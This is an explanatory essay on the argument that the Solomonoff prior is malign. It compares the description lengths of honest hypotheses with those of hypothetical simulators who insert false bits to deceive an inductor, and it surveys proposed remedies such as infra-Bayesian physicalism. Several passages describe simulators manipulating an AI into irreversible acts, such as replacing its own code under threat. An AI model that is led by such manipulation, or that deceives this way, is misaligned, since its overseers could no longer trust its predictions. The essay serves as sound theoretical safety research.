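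In the Game of Life, the simulators Christiano describes could force a single cell to hold the data, one bit per generation, which would spare their program most of the work of reading a hard drive. He concedes that the engineering would be incredibly complex. If the grid began with a few live cells in one small region, the simulators could use a cell there, which is easier to specify than a distant one.

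The simulators can also use many outputs at once. Christiano suggests repeating the data in many places, encoding it in several ways, or writing it into the highest-energy events in the universe. If 1,000 output rules of equal length all lead to the same data, this saves about ten bits compared with a single rule.

The simulators benefit only from output rules that are both short and controllable by agents, and some short rules aren't controllable. One of the output rules given as examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is the parity of the total number of cells (whether it is odd or even). This rule is very short, but agents who wanted to set the parity of the live cells would have to account for the whole grid at once, including regions they can't reach.

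Christiano concedes that a camera on Earth exists earlier in history and has less going on around it for a search to sort through, but he considers both advantages tiny. He seems to be right about time coordinates, because acting a billion times later adds only about 30 bits, and the agents can wait for a moment with a short description, such as generation 2^1000. Still, 30 bits would matter if the gap turned out to be only a few dozen bits.

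In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked why an AI would find the simulation more plausible than the real world. Kosoy answered that the simulators write their data into something like electron spins, which are far easier to describe in terms of basic physics than a camera's pixels. The simpler description might save a hundred bits, a number Kosoy offered as an illustration and didn't derive, and that would make the simulation 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. Kosoy added that the simulation also explains why the AI is this particular agent, since this is the one the simulators want to influence, whereas the honest program has to include this as a brute fact.

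### Whether the agents can know their output

In 2021 the AI researcher Michael Cohen objected that the simulators can't know where a program reads. He pictured each hypothesis as a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine computes the agents' universe on its work tapes and prints on a separate output tape, which it never reads. Since nothing on the output tape affects the universe, the agents can't observe the output. They can't infer it from their physics either, because for every machine that prints a 1 in a given situation there is an equally simple machine that prints a 0.

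Cohen described a machine with two work tapes, an input tape and ten internal states. It can be in 80 situations, and in each it may print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, or about 2^127. Agents who understood their physics perfectly would still have no evidence favouring one of these rules over another, so a guess would be right with probability about 2^(−127), however intelligent they were.

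Christiano replied that the camera-reading program needs an output rule too. Allowing for 0 and 1 to be swapped halves the weight of both the camera-reading program and the simulator program. None of Cohen's 3^80 rules reads a hard drive, because that takes additional machinery, so the output rules for both kinds of program come from a much larger set. The relevant comparison is between the total weight of the rules that agents can use and the total weight of the rules that read the camera.

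Wrong guesses don't spoil the simulators' message either. Suppose the feed so far is 0110 and the agents want the inductor to expect a 1. They write 01101 in the chosen place. A program that swaps 0s and 1s prints 10010, which differs from the feed at the first bit, so that program drops out of the sum and adds no weight to a 0. The remaining programs are those whose output rule the agents guessed correctly, and the length of that rule already accounts for the chance of guessing it.

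Cohen also argued that the agents should least expect the output to come from a simple region, because a much simpler machine could have printed whatever happens there. This is true of a region that nobody has altered, but once agents copy a complicated camera feed into it, the shortest program for its contents may well be one that computes the agents.

Cohen's objection is stronger against the agents' motives than against their ability. People don't usually act on a guess that has one chance in 2^127 of being right, and he complained that Christiano's story replaces sensible goal-directed behaviour with coin flips at every step. He later granted that agents aren't completely ignorant. If they expect their output to be simple relative to their world, writing a 1,000-bit string somewhere makes that string more likely to appear in the output. But he thought this gave them extremely limited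 and imprecise control.

### The bits that choose the camera

Even with a perfect output channel, a simulator program prints x only if the agents chose to copy this camera. Cohen argued that their choice must contain the camera's specification, so the "bits to specify camera on earth" appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. He granted that the agents can save bits in one way, by ignoring every stream except those on which somebody using the universal prior bases an important decision. He and Christiano called this saving an anthropic update, because the agents reason from the assumption that somebody's use of the prior has given them a chance of influence.

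Let h be the length of the honest program for x, and let Z be the probability that a randomly programmed computer prints one of the important streams. Suppose the agents copy important streams in proportion to their weight in the universal prior. The camera's stream then gets a share of 2^(−h)/Z. Let s be the number of bits for everything else on the simulators' side, including their universe, the output rule and their decision to act. The simulator hypothesis has a total length of

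s + h − log2(1/Z),

and subtracting this from h gives

gap = log2(1/Z) − s.

The result no longer depends on the length of the honest program. Making one camera harder to describe doesn't help the simulators by itself, because agents who weight their targets this way give that camera less attention. The simulators gain only if knowing that a stream is important narrows the set of candidate streams by more than s bits.

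Christiano found it awkward to treat a rather small number as the difference between two giant ones. He preferred to count the predictions that the simulators want to influence and take the base-2 logarithm. The two methods agree. If there are T important streams, each with an honest program of h bits, then Z is T × 2^(−h), each stream gets a share of 1/T, and the simulators' total length is

s + log2 T.

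The agents' choice among a billion equally attractive targets adds about 30 bits. If Kosoy's hundred-bit saving covers everything in s, about 70 bits of it would be left, and with 2^100 targets none would.

So the bits that cancel are those that distinguish this camera from the other targets. An address also has to distinguish the camera from empty space, and a read-out rule has to distinguish a sensible decoding from equally long procedures that yield garbage. The simulators' program needs no extra code for either, because the agents can examine a simulation of our universe and see which objects are cameras and how they work. If most of a bridge rule's length is needed to rule out empty space and garbage, Cohen's cancellation removes only a small part of that length.

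The length of our laws of physics favours neither hypothesis, because longer laws lengthen the honest program and also reduce the share our universe gets from agents who weight universes by simplicity. The simulator hypothesis must also specify the simulators' own laws, which adds to s. Christiano expects those laws to be very short, since Turing machines with only two to four states could probably produce a universe rich enough for life.

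Simulators can't improve their average advantage by concentrating on a few targets. Suppose each civilization attacks only one target in 128, which gives each target it picks seven more bits of advantage. If many civilizations choose independently, only about one in 128 will pick a given camera, so their combined weight on that camera is about the same as if each had attacked every target.

### A truthful program with the same advantage

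Cohen's main objection was that a program can use the fact that a stream is important without simulating any agents. His rival program contains a definition of the universal prior, restricts it to streams on which important decisions depend, and selects one of those streams in proportion to its weight. It has the same advantage over physics plus a pointer as the simulators have, because it also ignores empty space. But its output is truthful, because it contains no agents who might insert a false bit.

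If the rival takes d bits for everything except the choice of stream, its total length is d + h − log2(1/Z). The simulators' total has the same last two terms, so the two lengths differ only in d and s. Cohen estimated both, breaking the estimate of s into steps.

| What the program must account for | Cohen's estimate (bits) | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program hasn't printed anything before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
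| The agents guess an output they can control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to write streams that matter to important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| Simulators' total | 96, later 81 | |
| Directly encoded rival | 30 | 18–100 |

The first estimates give the rival an advantage of 66 bits, or about 7 × 10^19 to 1, and the revision reduces it to 51 bits. The ranges are much less decisive, since the low ends of the simulators' steps add up to 47 bits, well under the high end for the rival. Each range is Cohen's 50% interval for what his own estimate would be after an hour of working alone and writing up his reasoning. He also noted that the ranges are fairly correlated, so their errors can't be treated as independent and expected to average out.

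Cohen's estimates nevertheless count against the view that the simulator hypothesis loses because it has too many steps. If the bridge rule takes 1,000 bits and there are a billion targets, the simulator hypothesis takes 96 + 30 = 126 bits, far fewer than physics plus a pointer. Cohen's rival program takes only 30 + 30 = 60 bits, so his conclusion depends on that program being about as short as he thinks.

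In 2016 Christiano argued that describing the universal prior inside a program is harder than describing a universe with life. Even a simple interpreter, a program that runs other programs, is far more complicated than the simplest universes one can write in the same language. Cohen replied that agents require the same extra complexity, since a universe complex enough for advanced agents is also complex enough for computation. He therefore expected worlds that organize themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as worlds that organize themselves into life. His reply establishes that such computations exist somewhere, but a program still needs an instruction that finds the right one and prints its result. Neither Christiano nor Cohen estimated the complexity of that instruction separately.

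They also disagreed about the civilizations' motives. The last two steps come to 20 bits, which implies that about one civilization in a million tries to manipulate the prior. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not totally indefensible. Cohen's five bits for deception came from his view that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to influence their output would do so only to survive, because they'd expect somebody to stop simulating them after a wrong bit. Christiano replied that nobody is running their universe. Somebody in another world is only reasoning about the universal prior, so a wrong bit wouldn't end their existence.

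He also thought that motives should add few bits, because a civilization can commit to acting with a small probability. A 1% chance of acting adds about 7 bits. If the simulators start with 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, they have 99.9% of the combined weight, and if they act with a probability of one half, they still have 99.8%. The argument works only if their advantage is already large.

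His most important reply concerned the first three rows of the table. Cohen's rival scans many possible worlds for important decisions, so Christiano argued that a fair comparison should let the simulators' program scan them too. It could search for a beacon, a pattern that agents can build and a short program can recognize. He thought it extremely likely that some beacon would be easier to specify than "a stream that matters to an important decision", since the agents can choose the pattern with the shortest description. If the pattern rarely occurs unless built for this purpose, the scan also makes most of the fourth row unnecessary.

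Cohen agreed that scanning would shorten the simulators' program significantly, but pointed out that scanning needs extra code to decide which beacon takes precedence and how to turn it into bits. He also warned that a narrower category doesn't necessarily take more bits to define. For instance, "prime number" is probably easier to specify than "number with fewer than six factors", although every prime fits both descriptions. As a very preliminary guess, he put the lengths of the two scanning routines within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

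With Cohen's other numbers, that difference could decide the matter either way. The beacon routine has to be more than 20 bits shorter than the importance routine if the simulators need all 20 bits for motives, but only more than five bits shorter if they need just the five bits for deception. Christiano noted that the result is close to all or nothing. Agents whose channel outweighs the importance routine can take over every important prediction, while agents whose channel falls well short can take over only a tiny fraction. Both programs avoid the thousands of bits of bridge rule, so those bits no longer affect the comparison.

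### One inductor or many

The number of targets depends on how many people use the universal prior. Steiner divided the simulators' choice into picking out our universe and then picking out one user within it. If only one prediction in the universe uses the prior, the second part takes almost no bits, and he concluded that the simulators will control that prediction. If every similar observer uses it, picking one of them takes as many bits for the simulators as for the honest program. The choice then gives the simulators no advantage to offset their disadvantages elsewhere, and the prediction is probably safe.

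He made an exception for unusual users. The first person in a universe to come across such a predictor is easy to single out if they use it for a crucial decision that greatly affects everyone else, even if billions of people use it later. They are even more exposed if they have never heard these arguments, because the simulators can count on them to trust the prediction.

Kosoy makes a similar point with a fantasy story. Wizards summon a godlike intelligence to save their world, and it wonders why it is itself rather than a wizard or a milkmaid. It concludes that somebody is simulating its point of view because its decisions matter so much. A milkmaid in the same world has less reason to conclude this, since attackers would gain little by targeting her.

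Steiner overstates the simulators' margin in the case of a single user. Most of the 10^8 bits in his pointer record random events and cancel, so the margin is only the length of the real bridge rule. His safe case also assumes that the simulators' fixed overhead exceeds the code the honest program needs to recognize an observer. If recognition takes more code than the overhead, the simulators are ahead even when every observer is a target.

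The simulators would also need enough computing power to examine whole universes and to anticipate a predictor that no computer can run, which some critics consider impossible.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* says that the argument for malignity doesn't depend much on the part about Solomonoff induction, and that a more general argument can replace it. That may be true of an AI that asks itself who might be simulating it, but for an inductor we have to count the bits needed to specify each hypothesis.

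### The toy universe with simulators

In the toy universe, the shortest honest address took 35 bits, 25 for the search routine and 10 for choosing one of the 2^10 cameras. The comparison with simulators assumes that their laws are as long as the toy universe's, that the honest read-out rule takes no extra bits, and that the simulators need 20 bits for everything except the choice of camera. Twenty bits is at the low end of Christiano's 2016 guess, in which such agents hold between a millionth and a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting.

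| Case | Honest program | Simulators' program | Gap | Odds for the simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2^10 cameras are targets | 35 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 5 | 32 to 1 |
| Only this camera is a target | 35 | 20 | 15 | 32,768 to 1 |
| Streams of 100 random bits, all cameras are targets | 125 | 120 | 5 | 32 to 1 |

In the first case, both sides need ten bits to choose among the cameras, and these cancel. The five-bit gap is the difference between the 25 bits the honest program uses to recognize a camera and the simulators' 20. If the simulators needed 26 bits, they would lose by one. With Cohen's revised total of 81, they would lose by 56, although he did not estimate it for this toy universe.

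The second case is Steiner's unusual user. The simulators know which camera matters, so they save the ten bits that the honest program needs to pick it out of the list.

In the third case, both programs need 100 bits for the noise, and neither needs the ten bits for choosing a camera, as with the earlier noisy streams. The gap is the same as in the first case.

Suppose the streams are still pure noise but the simulators target only one camera. The totals remain 120 and 125, because the agents copy the target's 100 random bits, which match x with probability 2^(−100), just as before. The target's unusual features would matter only if they affected the data. Here, nothing in x shows whether it came from the target, so the inductor can't favor the simulator hypothesis for choosing the right camera.

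Suppose instead that the laws fix the first ten bits of every stream, differently for each camera, so that a stream shows which camera it came from, and only the other 90 bits are random. The honest program then needs 25 + 10 + 90 = 125 bits. A program whose simulators target every camera needs 20 + 10 + 90 = 120, but one whose simulators target only this camera needs 20 + 90 = 110, which is again 15 fewer than the honest program. If a real camera were in an unusual position, its footage would probably show that, for instance because it filmed the laboratory where somebody is about to use the predictor.

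An honest program can use such clues as well. Suppose only one camera in the toy universe feeds an inductor, and a 30-bit routine can recognize it directly. The honest program then doesn't have to pick the camera from a list, so its total falls from 35 bits to 30 and the gap from 15 to 10. With an 18-bit routine, the honest program would be two bits shorter than the simulators' program, making it a small-scale version of Cohen's rival.

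### What would settle the comparison

To establish Premise 3, a defender has to describe an output rule that agents could find and control, and estimate the combined weight of the universes in which they would use it. The resulting s must be smaller than log2(1/Z), or physics plus a pointer outweighs the simulators. It must also be smaller than the length of any truthful routine that picks out important streams. The second requirement is harder to check because it covers every such routine, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano's observation that a beacon can be whatever is easiest to recognize is a good reason to expect a short output rule. But it doesn't settle how many civilizations would build the beacon, and each halving of that number adds one bit to s.

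A sceptic could defeat the premise by writing a short routine that recognizes important streams, which would support Cohen's estimate of 30 bits, or by showing that the simulators have so many equally attractive targets that choosing this camera takes as many bits as pointing to it directly. The sceptic could also argue that agents would rarely attempt the manipulation, but attempts would have to be very rare to matter. If the simulators had a 1,000-bit advantage over every truthful program, an attempt by one civilization in a million would reduce it only to 980 bits.

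Measuring the bridge rule alone can't settle the matter. If it takes 10,000 bits, physics plus a pointer is a weak competitor, but we still wouldn't know whether the programs that beat it are deceptive or truthful. If it takes only a few hundred bits, specifying the simulators could use up much of what they save by avoiding it, even before counting the bits needed for the agents' choice of target.

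## Why further data does not repay the difference

Solomonoff induction learns any computable source after few errors, and a camera feed supplies millions of bits a second. One might therefore expect the feed to correct a bad prior almost at once, even if the gap is a few hundred or a few thousand bits. Kosoy and Appel raise this objection themselves in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. In their version, the inductor should learn a bridge rule quickly because it needs only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to predict its inputs as well as any thousand-bit predictor does.

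### The bound on total error

Let μ be the true source of the feed, meaning the probability distribution over possible streams that the physics, the address and the read-out rule together determine, and let K be its description length. Chance events in the feed don't add to K, because μ specifies only their probabilities.

The universal prior includes μ with a weight of about 2^(−K), so M(x) is at least 2^(−K) × μ(x) for every string x. Taking logarithms gives

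ln(μ(x) / M(x)) ≤ K ln 2,

however long x is. The left side is a sum with one term per bit, and each term measures how much worse the inductor predicted that bit than μ did. On average, a term is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. Let S_n be the expected squared difference between the probabilities that μ and the inductor give to a 0 at step n. Then

S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K.

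*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls this a celebrated result of Solomonoff's. For K = 1,000 the limit is about 347, and for K = 30,000 it is about 10,400.

The limit on the sum also limits how often the inductor can be badly wrong. By a formula in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, the expected number of steps at which its probability is off by more than ε is at most the sum divided by ε². With a sum of 347, the expected number of steps with an error above 0.1 is at most about 34,700, which is 3.5 milliseconds of feed at 10 million bits a second.

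The objection is therefore correct about the number of errors, but the bound does not restrict when they happen. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that because M is universal, nothing useful can be said about its accuracy at any particular step. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that, for a deterministic source, the inductor's probability of error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, but the simulators need only one of those exceptions.

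### Odds between hypotheses that agree

Data changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they give different probabilities to what happens. If P and Q are the probabilities that the honest and simulator hypotheses give to the feed so far, and the simulators start with a lead of g bits, their odds are

2^g × Q / P.

Suppose both give the same probability to every bit for a million steps. Then Q / P is still 1, and a 100-bit gap gives the same odds at the millionth step as at the first, 2^100 (about 10^30) to 1. By contrast, a rival that treats a perfectly predictable feed as coin flips loses one bit per step, so its 100-bit lead is gone after 100 steps. This is why Kosoy and Appel say that Solomonoff induction eliminates junk hypotheses very quickly but may be slow to separate the few that predict well.

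The million quiet steps are consistent with the error bound. The inductor puts nearly all its weight on the wrong hypothesis, but its predictions match those of the true one, so its total error hardly grows.

The simulators' lead also limits how many times they can deceive the inductor. If the inductor gives a false bit a probability of 1 − 2^(−a), the programs that predicted it drop out when the true bit arrives, and the total weight shrinks by a factor of 2^a. The honest program never drops out, so simulators with a 100-bit lead can use up only about 100 bits in total. They could all lie at once, leaving the truth a probability of about 2^(−100), or split into groups that tell ten lies at different times, each of which the inductor gives a probability of about 99.9%.

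A hundred-bit lead therefore does little harm to somebody who uses the inductor for thousands of small, separate decisions, because the inductor can favor a false bit in at most a hundred or so of them. It could be disastrous for somebody who makes one irreversible decision. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy described simulators who predict something wonderful if an AI replaces itself with different code and something horrible if it doesn't. The next observation would refute the prediction, but by then the AI has replaced itself. Filan added a version in which the prediction is never tested. The simulators threaten terrible consequences if the AI ever departs from a certain policy, so it never does and never learns that the threat was false. This version requires an agent that chooses actions.

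### What can shrink the gap before the lie

A rival that copies the predictable part of the feed perfectly can still lose weight on the noise. Suppose a bit is truly random and the rival gives one outcome a probability of 0.51. It loses about 0.0003 bits per step on average. At 10 million such bits a second, it loses about 2,900 bits a second, enough to erase a 100-bit lead in about 35 milliseconds. In general, a rival that misjudges the probability of a fair bit by δ loses about 2.9 × δ² bits per step. To keep its loss under 100 bits over a year of such feed, it would have to get the probabilities right to within about 3 parts in 10 million.

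Simulators who use an approximate model of our physics to save computation would fail this test quickly, but further data does not count against simulators who compute our laws exactly and draw chance events with the true probabilities.

A program with a built-in break has to encode the step n at which it breaks, which can also take bits. The coin-flip programs that switch to heads likewise have to encode when they switch. Chernov and colleagues show that after n zeros the inductor gives a break at that point a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the description length of n.

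The simulators' program doesn't have to contain n, because its inhabitants pick the moment while it runs. But if different simulators pick different moments, their combined weight shrinks as each group lies and is ruled out. Suppose their weight is spread evenly over 2^30 equally attractive moments. At the first moment, only a 2^(−30) share of the simulators lie, so the inductor gives the false bit almost no probability. By the last, the remaining group has 2^(−30) of the original weight, and a 100-bit lead has become a 70-bit lead, which is still enough to make the inductor almost certain of the false bit. Timing therefore matters if the lead is a few dozen bits, and makes little difference if it is hundreds.

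### Truthful programs that learn from the feed

The odds between two agreeing programs stay fixed, but the sum also contains truthful programs that share the simulators' advantage up to some point. One such program runs the simulators' universe for the first l bits, then computes the true source μ from those bits and switches to it. It is longer than the simulators' program only by the bits needed to specify l and to compute μ from x, the feed so far.

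Chernov and colleagues proved a theorem that covers this case. For any continuation y of the feed,

log2(μ(y|x) / M(y|x)) ≤ K(μ|x) + K(l) + a constant,

where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when given x. The simulators' lead over all truthful programs combined can't be larger than the right-hand side. The term K(l) is small, since the switch can come at a round number such as step 2^40. If the feed reveals its own source cheaply, the simulators' lead is small too, even if the honest program is very long.

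Chernov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a source that endlessly repeats one random 512 by 512 pixel image. The image contains about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows millions of errors, but the inductor makes almost none after seeing the image once. In another of their examples, the data begins with a program for π and continues with the digits of π. Similarly, somebody who knew the honest program could send its text to the inductor before the camera's bits. A truthful program with very little code of its own could then read and run that text.

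However, nobody has the honest program, and footage from an ordinary camera does not show the program's source code. A routine that extracted the laws of physics and the camera's position from pixels would probably be long, but nobody has estimated its length. Premise 4 requires it to be long, because the simulators keep a 1,000-bit lead only if the true source takes roughly 1,000 bits to describe even for a program that already has the whole feed.

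### Learners that need more data

Kosoy and Appel's first answer to the objection is that practical algorithms may need an amount of data that grows faster than description length. They cite a result on Thompson sampling, a method for choosing actions under uncertainty. At each round, the decision-maker draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then sees the reward for that action only.

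Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bounded the reward that this method loses, compared with always taking the best action. For problems in which an action's average reward depends linearly on d known features, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss over T rounds is at most

√(H × d × T / 2),

where H is the entropy of the best action, a measure of how uncertain the decision-maker initially is about which action is best. Dividing by T shows that the average loss per round is at most ε once T reaches H × d / (2ε²). With H = 100, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that takes 50,000 rounds.

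Kosoy and Appel say the required time grows as the square of the entropy. With d fixed, the formula gives only linear growth, so doubling H to 200 doubles the time to 100,000 rounds. Growth is quadratic when the number of features increases in proportion to the entropy, since doubling both gives 200,000 rounds. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) states the general bound, which replaces d/2 with an "information ratio" that reflects how the algorithm trades immediate reward against information. The example therefore supports faster-than-linear growth only for problems in which gaining information also requires giving up more immediate reward as the uncertainty increases.

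Their other example shows this clearly. An agent has to enter an n-digit password, is rewarded if it is right, and otherwise can only try again. The learning time grows at least in proportion to 2^n, so 20 binary digits can take about a million attempts. Chernov and colleagues point out that even a universal predictor has to try the possibilities one by one if it learns only whether each guess was correct. It can make about 2^K errors instead of K. If it saw the password once, it would make almost no further errors. The example therefore applies to agents with sparse rewards, including ideal ones such as AIXI, but not to an inductor that receives every bit of its feed.

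Some approximations do worse than the inductor even when given every bit. A common one, minimum description length (MDL), keeps only the best hypothesis instead of adding up the weights of all of them. Chernov and colleagues explain that an error by the full mixture removes about half of the hypotheses by weight, whereas an error by MDL may remove only one. For deterministic sources, MDL's bounds can be exponentially worse than the mixture's. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* constructs universal machines on which MDL, even when predicting a fair coin, has a total squared error of order 2^N, where N is a number built into the machine.

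Not every approximation has this problem. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* considered an inductor restricted to programs below some fixed length and running time. It makes at most about K bits' worth of mistakes more than any K-bit predictor within those limits. This answers Kosoy and Appel on data but not on computation, since the number of programs to run grows exponentially with the length limit. The guarantee also does not cover an honest program that takes longer than the limit to compute a universe. Neth adds that different computable approximations to Solomonoff prediction do not always converge with one another, so a given approximation may not keep the ideal method's guarantees.

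### A test strict enough for a 500-bit rival

Kosoy and Appel's remaining reply applies to the ideal inductor. If a simple program predicts well but contains malign agents, the inductor doesn't "have the luxury of 500 bits of complexity wiggle room", because 500 bits is a factor of 2^500 in probability. They consider worst-case testing in the style of KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". They say this would require a very aggressive threshold.

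Suppose the learner predicts a bit only if the programs that predict the opposite hold less than a 2^(−500) share of the weight, and otherwise asks for the answer. This rule would catch a lie by simulators with a lead of just under 500 bits, because the honest program's share would be large enough to force a question. But on a feed of only zeros, a program that breaks the pattern at step n needs about 2 log2 n bits more than one that doesn't, plus a constant, so its share stays above the threshold until n is around 2^250. A camera running at 10 million bits a second since the Big Bang would have sent only about 2^82 bits, and the learner would have asked about every one of them.

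The test is more feasible for small gaps. For a gap of g bits, the threshold is 2^(−g). When the source is deterministic, each question removes at least that share of the remaining weight, and the total can't fall below 2^(−K), so there can be at most about 0.7 × K × 2^g questions. With K = 1,000 and a 30-bit gap, the limit is about 7 × 10^11 questions, or 21 hours of feed. With a 500-bit gap, it is about 2 × 10^153 questions.

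## Priors and formalisms that change the cost

When the gap is hundreds of bits, no practical amount of testing removes the simulators' lead. To prevent such a gap, Kosoy has proposed a prior that gives bridge rules their own budget and, as an alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses need no bridge rule. Müller instead drops the assumption that there is a world in which the observer has to be located.

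### A separate budget for bridge rules

Kosoy sketched the prior in an online exchange with Christiano about how much a malign hypothesis could outweigh the true one. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the factor was 2^100 or more. Kosoy conceded that simulators could compress the bridge rules a lot, and suggested building each hypothesis in four steps.

1. Draw a program from the universal prior. This program supplies the physics, and its output is a record of a universe.
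2. Draw a number n, with probability proportional to n^(−1−α), where α is far below 1.
3. Draw a random finite automaton with n states. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states. Its transition table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol, and all tables are equally likely.
4. Feed the program's output to the automaton. The result is the predicted data stream.

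The distribution in step 2 has a very heavy tail. With α = 0.01, about half of the probability falls on automata with more than 2^100 states.

Kosoy expects physics to have a short description but possibly to need an enormous amount of computation, and she expects bridge rules to have long descriptions but need little computation. The universal prior penalizes both by length. In her version, every hypothesis comes with a large automaton, so simulators should gain nothing by writing their data in an easy place. She thought this could be made into a theorem that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information end up with similar beliefs as α approaches 0. The new prior differs from the universal prior only by a constant factor, which theorists usually ignore, but the simulators' lead of 2^100 is also a constant factor.

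Christiano had tried something similar and run into trouble with giant universes. A very short program can run every possible program, and the record of its run contains every computable data stream, including ours. If the bridge rule carries no complexity penalty, it can pick the right computation out of that record. The hypothesis would be extremely short but would explain nothing, like the program that counts in binary forever.

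Kosoy answered that her bridge rules are not free, because a random automaton is unlikely to do any particular job. To filter out the results of one n-bit program, an automaton needs a number of particular states that grows at least in proportion to n. Suppose that it needs exactly n, and that the random automaton has m states and reads binary symbols. There are m!/(m − n)! ways to assign the n roles to its states, and for each of them 2n entries in the transition table must be right, each with probability 1/m. The chance of success is about

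m!/(m − n)! × m^(−2n) ≈ m^(−n).

For a 100-bit program and an automaton with 1,000 states, the chance is 10^(−300), or about 2^(−997). Choosing the same program in step 1 would have taken 100 bits. Even at the most favourable size, about 125 states, the chance is about 2^(−780). Hypotheses that move the choice of program into the bridge rule therefore get much less weight than those that make it in step 1.

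This answers Christiano's objection, but the same calculation applies to the honest hypothesis. If decoding a camera takes 1,000 particular states with all their transitions, a random automaton of the best size contains them with a probability of about 2^(−11,000). If α is 0.01, simulators whose data a three-state automaton can read incur a penalty of roughly 15 bits. As sketched, the prior seems to leave the simulators with a large advantage, unless a vast number of different automata decode the camera equally well. The automaton can't encode the address either, because it would need at least A states to skip the first A symbols of a record by counting. The address therefore has to stay in the program from step 1, where it adds as many bits as before. Kosoy offered the automaton only as an illustration, and some other class of easily computed rules might do better.

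Christiano also doubted the general strategy of writing down the right prior. He thought that a universal prior was predictably bad in ways besides its treatment of bridge rules and important decisions. He named the anthropic update and the philosophical question of what kind of programming language to use, and he feared that simulators could exploit any remaining flaw. He preferred to make the predictor as good a reasoner as any agent inside its hypotheses. If those agents have noticed that certain decisions matter more, the predictor should have noticed too, which is also the idea behind Cohen's importance prior.

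Kosoy replied that most flaws in the prior hurt the simulators as well as the correct hypothesis. A prior that favours universes with some odd feature also favours simulators from such universes. Those simulators will tend to share the bias and target universes with the same feature, which makes them weaker competitors in ours. This is plausible for a quirk in how the prior ranks physical laws, but it doesn't help with the preference for short read-out rules, which simulators can exploit without sharing.

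### Searching the universe for one's own program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in 2021, removes the bridge rule from the hypothesis. The hypothesis describes the universe impartially, and the agent works out what it would see there by searching for places where its own program runs. Kosoy told Filan that *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Orseau and Ring, tried to extend AIXI in this direction, but that its solution had problems and was not widely adopted.

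A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical universe and the outputs of programs. Each hypothesis may describe the universe in its own terms, such as particles or quantum fields. A "computational universe" is a table that assigns an output to every program, and the agent doesn't know which table is correct because it can't run every program. If a computer is about to display a program's result, the agent is uncertain about both the number on the screen and the program's output, but knows that the two will match. The method relies on such links between physics and computation. Programs that never halt also get an entry in the table, which Kosoy considers harmless because no physical evidence about such an entry will ever turn up.

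An infra-Bayesian agent represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and it chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. The method depends on using a set because, to find out whether the universe runs a program, the agent has to ask what the world would look like if the program's output were different. A single probability distribution over the outputs is too restrictive for that question. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the method fails, implying more or less that every program is always running.

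*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the formalism's philosophy as computationalist, meaning that whether something exists depends on whether the universe carries out a certain computation anywhere, in any way. Its example is the product 7 × 9. If every table compatible with a complete physical history gives 63, something in that history has computed the product. If one compatible table gives 16 and another 42, nothing in the history can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out mentally, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

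### The bridge transform, with a lamp

The bridge transform converts a joint belief about physics and computation into a belief about which computations the physics carries out. Under this transform, a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different.

Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, and the universe consists of one lamp, which is on or off. Kosoy and Appel proved that, in a case like this, the largest possible probability that the program is not running is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states, one for each output. With only two physical states, that distance is the difference between the two probabilities that the lamp is on.

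| Hypothesis about the lamp | On if the output is 1 | On if the output is 0 | Distance | Highest probability that the program is not running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp displays the output | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| A faulty wire links the program to the lamp | 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The lamp ignores the program | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The faulty wire example shows where the formula comes from. Whatever the program outputs, the lamp is on with a probability of at least 20% and off with a probability of at least 10%. Together, these account for 30% of the probability, which could have come about without the program, so only the remaining 70% requires it.

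To find itself, the agent applies this test to its own source code, a program that takes the history of its observations as input and returns an action. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares the case where its program returns "lift the left hand" on the input "red room" with the case where it returns "lift the right hand". If the hypothesis implies a physically different universe in the two cases, the universe must be running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. If the universe is the same in both cases, the hypothesis doesn't predict a red room.

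In the toy universe, where the shortest address of a camera took 35 bits, this agent is a robot occupying one of the 2^40 cells. Lifting one hand rather than the other changes the contents of that cell, and comparing the two whole universes reveals the change wherever the cell is. The hypothesis contains the laws but no coordinates or list of cameras. It also needs no read-out rule, because the agent's source code already determines what counts as a red room arriving as input. That code serves as the bridge rule, and its length doesn't count against any hypothesis because all of them share it.

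The towel over the camera loses its strange effect for the same reason. A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when all the pixels go black would have to define that event in terms of fundamental physics. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the definition adds about as many bits as the agent's source code contains.

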